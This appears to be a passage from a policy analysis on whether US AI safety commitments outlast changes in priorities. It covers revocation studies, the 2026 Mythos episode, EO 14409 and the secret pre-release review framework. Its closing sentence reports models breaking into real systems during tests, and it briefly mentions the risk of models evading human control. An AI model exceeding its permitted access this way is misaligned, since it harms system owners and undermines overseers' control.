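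Agreement among voters may not be what protected state laws, since Congress also failed to pass measures that voters liked. In June 2026, two-thirds of each party wanted Congress to authorize the testing center by law, and it had not done so. If Congress followed public opinion on AI, it should have passed some of these measures as well as blocking the bans. The simpler explanation is that a divided Congress passes few laws of any kind, which leaves existing laws in place. That would explain both why state laws survived in 2025 and why the institute, which had no statute in 2024, didn't get one.

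Public opinion may have slightly strengthened opposition to a block on state AI laws. More Trump voters opposed such a block than supported one, so Republican senators had no reason to expect a backlash from their voters for voting against it. The governors and attorneys general who lobbied them also answer to voters. But these officials had their own powers to defend and might have objected regardless of public opinion.

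The second half of the explanation, that voters did not punish Trump because the issue had low salience, is plausible but hard to test. He was not on the ballot in 2026 and cannot run for president again, so any punishment would have fallen on his party. Republicans lost heavily, but only 1 percent of voters named AI, so little of that loss can be attributed to AI policy as a whole, and even less to a reporting duty that most people had probably never heard of.

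AI's low salience also made it safer for Republicans to disagree with Trump. Blackburn and the governors would have risked a great deal by opposing the ban on state laws if their voters had cared intensely about AI and taken Trump's side. Few voters felt that way, so these Republicans could defy him on AI and stay on good terms with his supporters.

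## Statistical studies: what makes executive commitments last

Too few decisions on AI have been made since 2024 to rank the threats to AI safety commitments, and most of those decisions involve one president. Researchers have studied thousands of older presidential orders and international agreements, mostly on other subjects. Their results give some idea of how often new leaders undo their predecessors' work and whether a commitment's legal form protects it. The results are much less useful for understanding partisan sorting, because the researchers did not measure how voters had divided over each policy.

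### Which orders presidents revoke

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The method follows each order from its signing until a president revokes it or the data end, and estimates which circumstances raise the risk of revocation in a given year.

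*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, summarizes her findings. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order if they were ideologically far from the president who signed it. They were less likely to revoke orders on foreign policy, orders based on a recent statute, and orders signed under divided government. EO 14110 had the last of these protections, since Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it. But its reporting duty relied on a 1950 law, which is weak evidence of recent support in Congress.

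Some of Thrower's estimates are fragile. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in her data, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. They also note that Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, almost a quarter of all the revocations she studied. The White House described those orders as obsolete or inactive, so Reagan was removing outdated orders more than changing policy. When Lowande and Poznansky reran her analysis, most effects grew, shrank or changed direction depending on which other factors they included. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

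They then ran a simpler test of whether a president revoked each order during the next full presidential term. The table shows the share of orders revoked, calculated from their estimates without control variables. It leaves out orders whose effects are hard to undo, such as those that set aside public land. Government is "unified" when one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress.

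| Government when the order was signed | Government in the next term | Revoked if the same party kept the White House (%) | Revoked if the other party won it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified | Unified | 8 | 28 |
| Unified | Divided | 15 | 19 |
| Divided | Unified | 13 | 20 |
| Divided | Divided | 17 | 15 |

EO 14110 belongs in the third row. A change of party raised the risk for such orders by about 7 points, much less than the 20 points in the first row. Four out of five third-row orders survived the next term even when the other party won.

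Orders with effects that are hard to undo were less likely to be revoked. For those orders, the share revoked after a change of party falls from 20 to 10 percent in the third row and from 28 to 14 percent in the first. A duty to send reports lacks this protection because its effects stop when it ends. A government testing laboratory with its own staff and computers would probably be harder to abolish.

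These averages may be too low for recent presidents. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In 2025 Trump revoked 67 of Biden's orders, about two in five, on his first day. That is twice the share in the third row, which covers a whole term.

### What restrains a president

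*Between Two Fires* also uses 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013 to examine what keeps presidents from revoking them. Presidents eventually revoked about a third, but an order had only a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked in an average year.

The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower under divided than unified government. Presidents also revoked more when Congress was deadlocked, presumably because it couldn't pass a law in response. Trump faced little of this restraint in January 2025 because Republicans held both chambers.

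Public opinion of the president also mattered. When the share of people who disapproved of the president rose from 28 to 46 percent, the odds of revocation fell by 83 percent. The odds were also 56 percent lower in presidential election years. But the public's interest in an order's subject had no statistically significant effect.

That last result fits the view that voters rarely protect a particular policy, but the measure of voters' interest is crude. It uses answers to a Gallup question about the country's most important problem, sorted into broad topics. An order on AI would share a topic with many unrelated orders, and a poll on that topic would not detect a small group of voters who cared a great deal about AI.

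### Alliances and changes of leader

A new president from another party usually has different supporters as well as different views. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether many countries kept their military alliances after a new leader took office with support from different domestic interests than the previous one. They were motivated by the worry that democracies might be unreliable partners because they replace their leaders often.

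Alliances became more likely to end early after a change in a leader's base of support, but mainly in countries that were not democracies. Such a change is therefore not always enough to break a commitment. Institutions may hold a new leader to an old promise, or the promise may have support beyond one leader's base.

The comparison with AI is loose, because alliances are formal promises, and other countries base their defense plans on them. If the United States broke one, its allies would notice at once and might retaliate. Few foreign governments had as much at stake in the reports that American companies owed the Commerce Department.

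### Treaties and executive agreements

The United States makes binding agreements with other countries mainly through treaties and *executive agreements*. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement does not, and usually rests on an ordinary law, often one that Congress passed beforehand. Presidents can also make some executive agreements on their own authority.

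Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements from the State Department's lists for 1982 to 2012. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 percent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. Treaties still lasted longer after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. They also lasted longer when he dropped the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, in case those were the ones presidents had made alone.

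The Senate's approval might make a commitment harder to abandon, or presidents might seek it only for commitments they already take seriously. Nyarko favors the second explanation. If he is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when a president has little support in the Senate, because only a president serious about a commitment would then go to the trouble of seeking its approval. The gap was slightly wider, with a treaty's risk of ending in a given year 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when support was weak and 69 percent lower when it was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

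If Senate approval itself protects a commitment, campaigners should try to turn existing AI promises into treaties. If presidents mostly seek approval for promises they already meant to keep, a treaty would do less to protect a promise its makers cared little about.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raises the more basic objection that many agreements end because the parties planned for them to end. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on American farm goods, adjusting the products and amounts each time. Nyarko's method counts an agreement that ends on schedule the same as one that a government abandons, even if a new agreement replaces it immediately. Koremenos compares this to treating a patient's last hospital visit as a failure when the broken limb has healed.

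One study of 76 international agreements involving the United States found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date, so some of the 35-point gap between the two probably reflects their design. The sample is too small to show how much.

Similar doubts apply to domestic laws. Thrower has written that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations. But politicians may find it easiest to pass laws on policies that both parties already accept, and those policies might have lasted as executive orders too. Attempts to write the AI Safety Institute into law failed, so it lacked whatever protection a law would have given it.

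### What would make something the main threat

Step 5 of the argument about the retreat ranks elite priorities as the main threat. To test a ranking, the threat from a cause needs a definition that researchers can measure. A natural one is how often the cause occurs, multiplied by how much it raises the chance of reversal:

threat = P(cause) × [P(reversal with the cause) − P(reversal without it)]

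The result is the number of extra reversals the cause produces per 100 commitments. A rare cause can therefore rank below a common one even if it has a larger effect on the commitments it touches.

One reason executive commitments end is a change of party in the White House. This happened in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024 (58 percent), including the last three.

The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 AI commitments, all made by executive order, face one presidential election. Voters have sorted by party on a fifth of them. The chances of reversal are:

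| Invented chance of reversal | Same party keeps the White House (%) | Other party wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters have not sorted | 5 | 25 |
| Voters have sorted | 5 | 65 |

- **Change of party:** This adds 20 points to the risk for the unsorted four-fifths and 60 points for the sorted fifth, or 28 points on average. Multiplied by 11/19, that makes about 16 extra reversals.
- **Sorting:** This adds 40 points if the other party wins and nothing otherwise, or 23 points on average. Multiplied by one-fifth, that makes about 5 extra reversals.

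A change of party is the bigger threat in this example, and would still be, by about 30 reversals to 19, if voters had sorted on four-fifths of the commitments.

That is partly built into the example. In the table, sorting adds reversals only when the other party wins, so a change of party is also a cause of each of them, and the same 5 reversals are counted in both totals. As long as that is true, and a change of party never makes a commitment safer, sorting can't account for more reversals than a change of party does, however common sorting is.

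Sorting would rank first only if it caused reversals when the same party stays in power. If the invented 5 percent in the lower left of the table were 45 percent, and voters had sorted on four-fifths of the commitments, sorting would cause 32 extra reversals and a change of party about 12. Such reversals could happen if a president's supporters turned against a commitment that he or his party had made. This is probably uncommon, since presidents tend to make commitments their supporters can accept.

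The definition leaves out how long a reversal lasts, as well as any commitments that sorting prevents governments from making at all.

A change of party is also only a rough proxy for a change in elite priorities, which can shift between elections, as with the halt to CAISI's publications, or stay the same after one. The 58 percent is therefore the frequency of party changes, which are one common occasion for new priorities. Nobody has counted how often elite priorities on AI change.

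### Why the two causes are hard to separate

The overlap would be worse in real data, because sorting can affect what a new president does. If Republican voters came to oppose AI testing, Republican candidates would have a reason to promise to end it. A candidate who won would then face pressure to act quickly, and the Congressional Research Service describes executive orders as one of the most expedient tools for that. A researcher would record a reversal after a change of party, even though sorting had motivated it.

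Sorting can also make a policy easier to reverse by keeping it from becoming law. When voters divide over a policy, legislators from one party may refuse to support a law, so the policy remains an executive order that the next president can cancel alone. A researcher who compared only executive orders would miss this effect, because none of those policies would have become law.

Thrower's finding about ideological distance is ambiguous in a similar way. Two presidents may be far apart because party leaders have moved apart, because voters have sorted and chosen more distant candidates, or both, and we can't tell from the distance alone which came first.

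Revocations have not risen steadily with sorting. Bush revoked more of his predecessor's orders in 2001 than Obama did in 2009 or Trump in 2017, although the parties' voters moved further apart over those years. This is weak evidence against an effect of sorting, because the number of revocations also depends on how many orders each president inherited and what was in them.

A better test would hold the change of president constant. Researchers could compare the Biden orders that Trump revoked on his first day with those he left in force, using pre-election polls to measure the partisan gap on as many of the policies as possible. Sorting would look more important if Trump was much more likely to revoke orders on policies that divided voters, and less important if he revoked popular and divisive policies at similar rates. The test would still miss any policies that sorting had kept from becoming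 orders or laws, and pollsters never asked about many of the subjects the orders cover.

### How far this applies to voluntary AI declarations

The studies of executive orders apply fairly well to EO 14110 but less well to the nonbinding declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Nyarko's data contain only binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, so Nyarko's data omit a large and growing part of international cooperation.

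Extending his result would suggest that nonbinding declarations are the least durable form of all. That may be true in practice, but it is hard to test using official records, because a president has to revoke an order publicly but can abandon a voluntary declaration by ignoring it. A study that counted only formal exits would show the Bletchley and Seoul declarations surviving the retreat, since the United States never withdrew its signatures.

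Agreements also differ in more than legal form. The legal scholar Raustiala distinguishes form from substance, which is how much policy change an agreement requires. A vague text can last a long time because no government finds it inconvenient. Koremenos makes this point about human rights treaties, arguing that the United States committed more deeply to a series of temporary agreements on coffee prices than to a permanent treaty against racial discrimination.

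To study how well voluntary AI declarations last, researchers would need to check whether a government still tests models, publishes the results and pays for the staff, both under the leaders who signed and under their successors.

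## The return to model testing in 2026: a second case under the same president

AI policy changed in 2025 just as a new party took over the White House, so it is hard to tell how much the election mattered. Policy's move back toward testing in 2026 is a useful second case because it happened under the same president.

### Mythos and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

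Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that White House officials began drafting an order on AI and cybersecurity because of models like Mythos. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the center could test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model could do if someone bypassed them. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

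The government technology site MeriTalk noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under Biden. Trump's Commerce Department renegotiated them to match its own priorities but did not cancel them. The May agreements therefore expanded a program that had continued through the retreat.

### The postponed order

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the new order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

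David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his White House job as AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Sacks called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead.

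Trump's own explanation was similar but vaguer. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

The evidence that Sacks changed the outcome is fairly good. It is weaker for Musk and Zuckerberg, although the headline *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) credits billionaires in general. Axios does not report what either man said to Trump, and Musk's xAI had signed its own testing agreement 16 days earlier. Axios also found that technology companies broadly supported testing.

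Other Trump allies, reportedly including Bessent, wanted him to sign. Days before the planned ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the MAGA movement urged him to go further and make testing of advanced models mandatory.

The postponement is also some evidence that Trump revoked EO 14110 more because he disliked AI regulation than because the order was Biden's. His own administration wrote the May draft, so hostility to Biden can't explain why he balked at it. He thought it might slow American companies. The Commerce Department also kept the 2024 testing agreements, which suggests that Biden-era AI policies could survive if they suited Trump's aims.

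### What Trump signed on June 2

Trump signed the order privately twelve days later. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary process, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
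2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

News reports generally described the 30 days as a period before public release. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden likewise expect a narrow release to partners after the government's review.

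Mitchell called the signed order "scaled-back", but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it "nearly identical" to the draft that leaked in May. The main known concession was a shorter review, which could have lasted up to 90 days in the earlier version, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The Examiner also reported that Sacks had an influential role in the new order. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the leaked draft had already done so in the same words.

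Cutting the 90-day review by two-thirds still made a practical difference. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. With the longer review, the government might have been examining all six at once, and a company that took part could have fallen three months behind one that didn't. But if Trump objected to any government role before release, he dropped most of that objection in twelve days, and nobody has publicly explained why.

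The White House played down the order. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it posted, adding that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. The Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considered the order a step in the right direction. He worried, though, that the NSA director's wide discretion would let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

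### Export controls on Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic said the directive might be a "misunderstanding" over security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute.

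The government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, so outside lawyers had to work from Anthropic's description. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found export law a strained basis for the directive. Adding the models themselves to the list of controlled items would have been a clearer route. Biden had issued a rule that would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, which made the administration's later intervention legally harder.

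Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access began to return on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

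OpenAI went through a milder version of the same thing. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

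The order explicitly did not authorize licensing, but within five weeks the government had influenced when two leading developers could offer their newest models to the public. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as a "de facto involuntary" approval system.

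The controls could instead have been part of a feud between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had been in dispute since February over military uses of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic and weren't seriously frightened by Fable. The request to OpenAI counts against that as a full explanation, because OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and no comparable dispute. But OpenAI received its request before launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using, so the feud may have made the government harsher.

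### The unpublished framework

An administration official said the voluntary framework was ready by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

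The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1. It wanted to know the framework's terms, participating companies and legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

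The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- The framework itself takes up seven pages and has the date July 31.
- A draft executive order on AI security is dated May 24, three days after Trump postponed the signing. The government cited this draft when asked for the framework's legal basis.
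- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

If the index is accurate, officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. They were still doing so in mid-September, which makes the spring and summer interventions look less like a brief reaction to Mythos. The government argued that releasing the records could gravely damage national security and expose confidential customer lists.

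According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was also unclear by mid-October which models the framework covered and whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The second question matters for Britain, whose AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary access to American models.

### How the terms compare with EO 14110

The new order, Executive Order 14409, aims to warn the government about dangerous models early, as EO 14110 did, but uses almost opposite means.

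| | EO 14110 (Biden, 2023) | EO 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Commerce set another threshold | Strong enough at hacking in a classified test |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and the company's own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Who must take part | Every company above the threshold | Nobody |
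| Risks | Cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What is public | The threshold and the proposed reporting rule, but not companies' answers | The order, but not the test or the framework |
| Legal basis for the AI provisions | Defense Production Act | No particular statute |

Trump's order goes further in one respect than EO 14110, which relied on companies' own tests. Officials with access to a model can look for dangers the company missed.

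A threshold based on hacking ability also identifies dangerous models better than one based on computing power, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. But Biden's computing threshold was easier to apply, because a developer could tell from its own records whether it had to report. Under Trump's order, it has to ask the NSA.

The framework's biggest weakness is that developers can stay out of it. Levi and colleagues see it as a continuation of the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. Those promises are a closer comparison than the mandatory part of EO 14110. They add that companies that stay out might find it harder to win government contracts. The Center for American Progress calls Biden's rules "small in comparison" with what Trump has built. That is true only if the export controls and informal pressure count as part of Trump's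 system, since his order itself imposes no duty on developers.

Those informal powers work poorly as commitments because nobody outside the process can check whether officials are testing models under the 2026 framework as they promised, or tell if they stop. Under EO 14110, by contrast, a company could read its obligations, and the public could comment on the rule that would have made them permanent.

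Just Security also argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. If so, the government can keep its current influence only as long as companies would rather cooperate than sue.

### Talks with China

The administration also moved toward international talks, though only with China. In September 2026 it announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

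Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement.

These talks reverse the refusal in Paris less than they may seem to. Michael Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in February 2026, and a private understanding between two powers is compatible with that. Unlike the Paris statement, the Shenzhen understanding has no text or list of signatories, so it would be hard to say which commitment a later president had broken.

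Trump's own voters put little obvious pressure on him to hold the talks, since most Republicans in the May Fox News poll wanted the US to act independently of other countries. They may feel differently about a deal with China that Trump negotiated himself, but then they would be following his lead.

### What the second case tests

The administration's departure from its 2025 course shows that AI policy can shift without a change of party. Voters do not appear to have driven the shift, since the Annenberg panel, polled before Mythos appeared and again after the order, showed only small changes in demand for regulation.

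So neither explanation fits well. The only people known to have changed the policy were the president, a few officials and a former adviser, and Congress did not vote on it. This is evidence that elite priorities caused the change, and it is stronger evidence than the 2025 retreat because fewer other things changed at the same time.

The panel has no data from April or May, so it would have missed a brief public alarm that faded by June. It also measured the whole public, while Trump may have paid more attention to a small group such as Bannon's. Because the case concerns a return to oversight, it shows that leaders' priorities can change policy in both directions, but not whether those priorities destroy more commitments than partisan sorting would.

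### Did new capabilities force the change?

The technology did change in the spring of 2026. The Mythos model explains why officials wrote an order at all and why it dealt with hacking. The Center for American Progress, despite its criticism, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against the model. If almost any president would have responded this way, the administration's priorities explain less of the response than they seem to.

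They explain the details much better than new abilities do. Mythos was as capable on May 21, when Trump refused to sign, as on June 2, when he signed, so new abilities can't explain the change. They also didn't determine that the review would be voluntary or last 30 days.

Priorities also affected when the government prepared. Biden's reporting duty covered automated hacking before any model was as good at it as Mythos. Trump abolished the duty, then acted once the capability had appeared. A government's priorities may matter most in the years before a danger is obvious, because afterward even reluctant leaders have a reason to respond.

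### Public worry and national security

Public worry about AI may have reassured Trump that his supporters wouldn't object to the return to model testing, even if it didn't cause it. Voters of both parties had favored safety rules for years, so worry alone doesn't explain why the government acted in 2026 and not earlier. Axios described Trump as trying to balance light regulation against growing hostility to AI, including in his own party.

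A president who wanted credit from worried voters would probably have advertised the policy. Trump signed the order in private, and his staff kept the framework secret and stressed how little they were overseeing. He may have skipped a second ceremony because he had canceled the first, but that doesn't explain the later secrecy.

A more serious objection is that the administration never returned to AI safety and was only protecting the country's computers. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the order as oversight of cybersecurity risks. Most of the order's provisions deal with defending government systems and other critical networks, and the White House called the models involved "cutting-edge cyber models".

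On this reading, Trump's priorities may not have changed much. He wanted American dominance, national security and few rules throughout, and Mythos brought national security into conflict with keeping rules few. CAISI's June 2025 task list had already included tests for cyber risks, so the administration would have expanded the part of AI safety it had always accepted and left out the rest.

The June order counts as an AI safety commitment, whatever its motive, because testing models for hacking ability is a way to limit a risk from AI. But it is narrow and does not address biological weapons or models that escape human control. By September, companies had disclosed several cases in which their models broke into real systems during tests, which raised concerns about loss of control.
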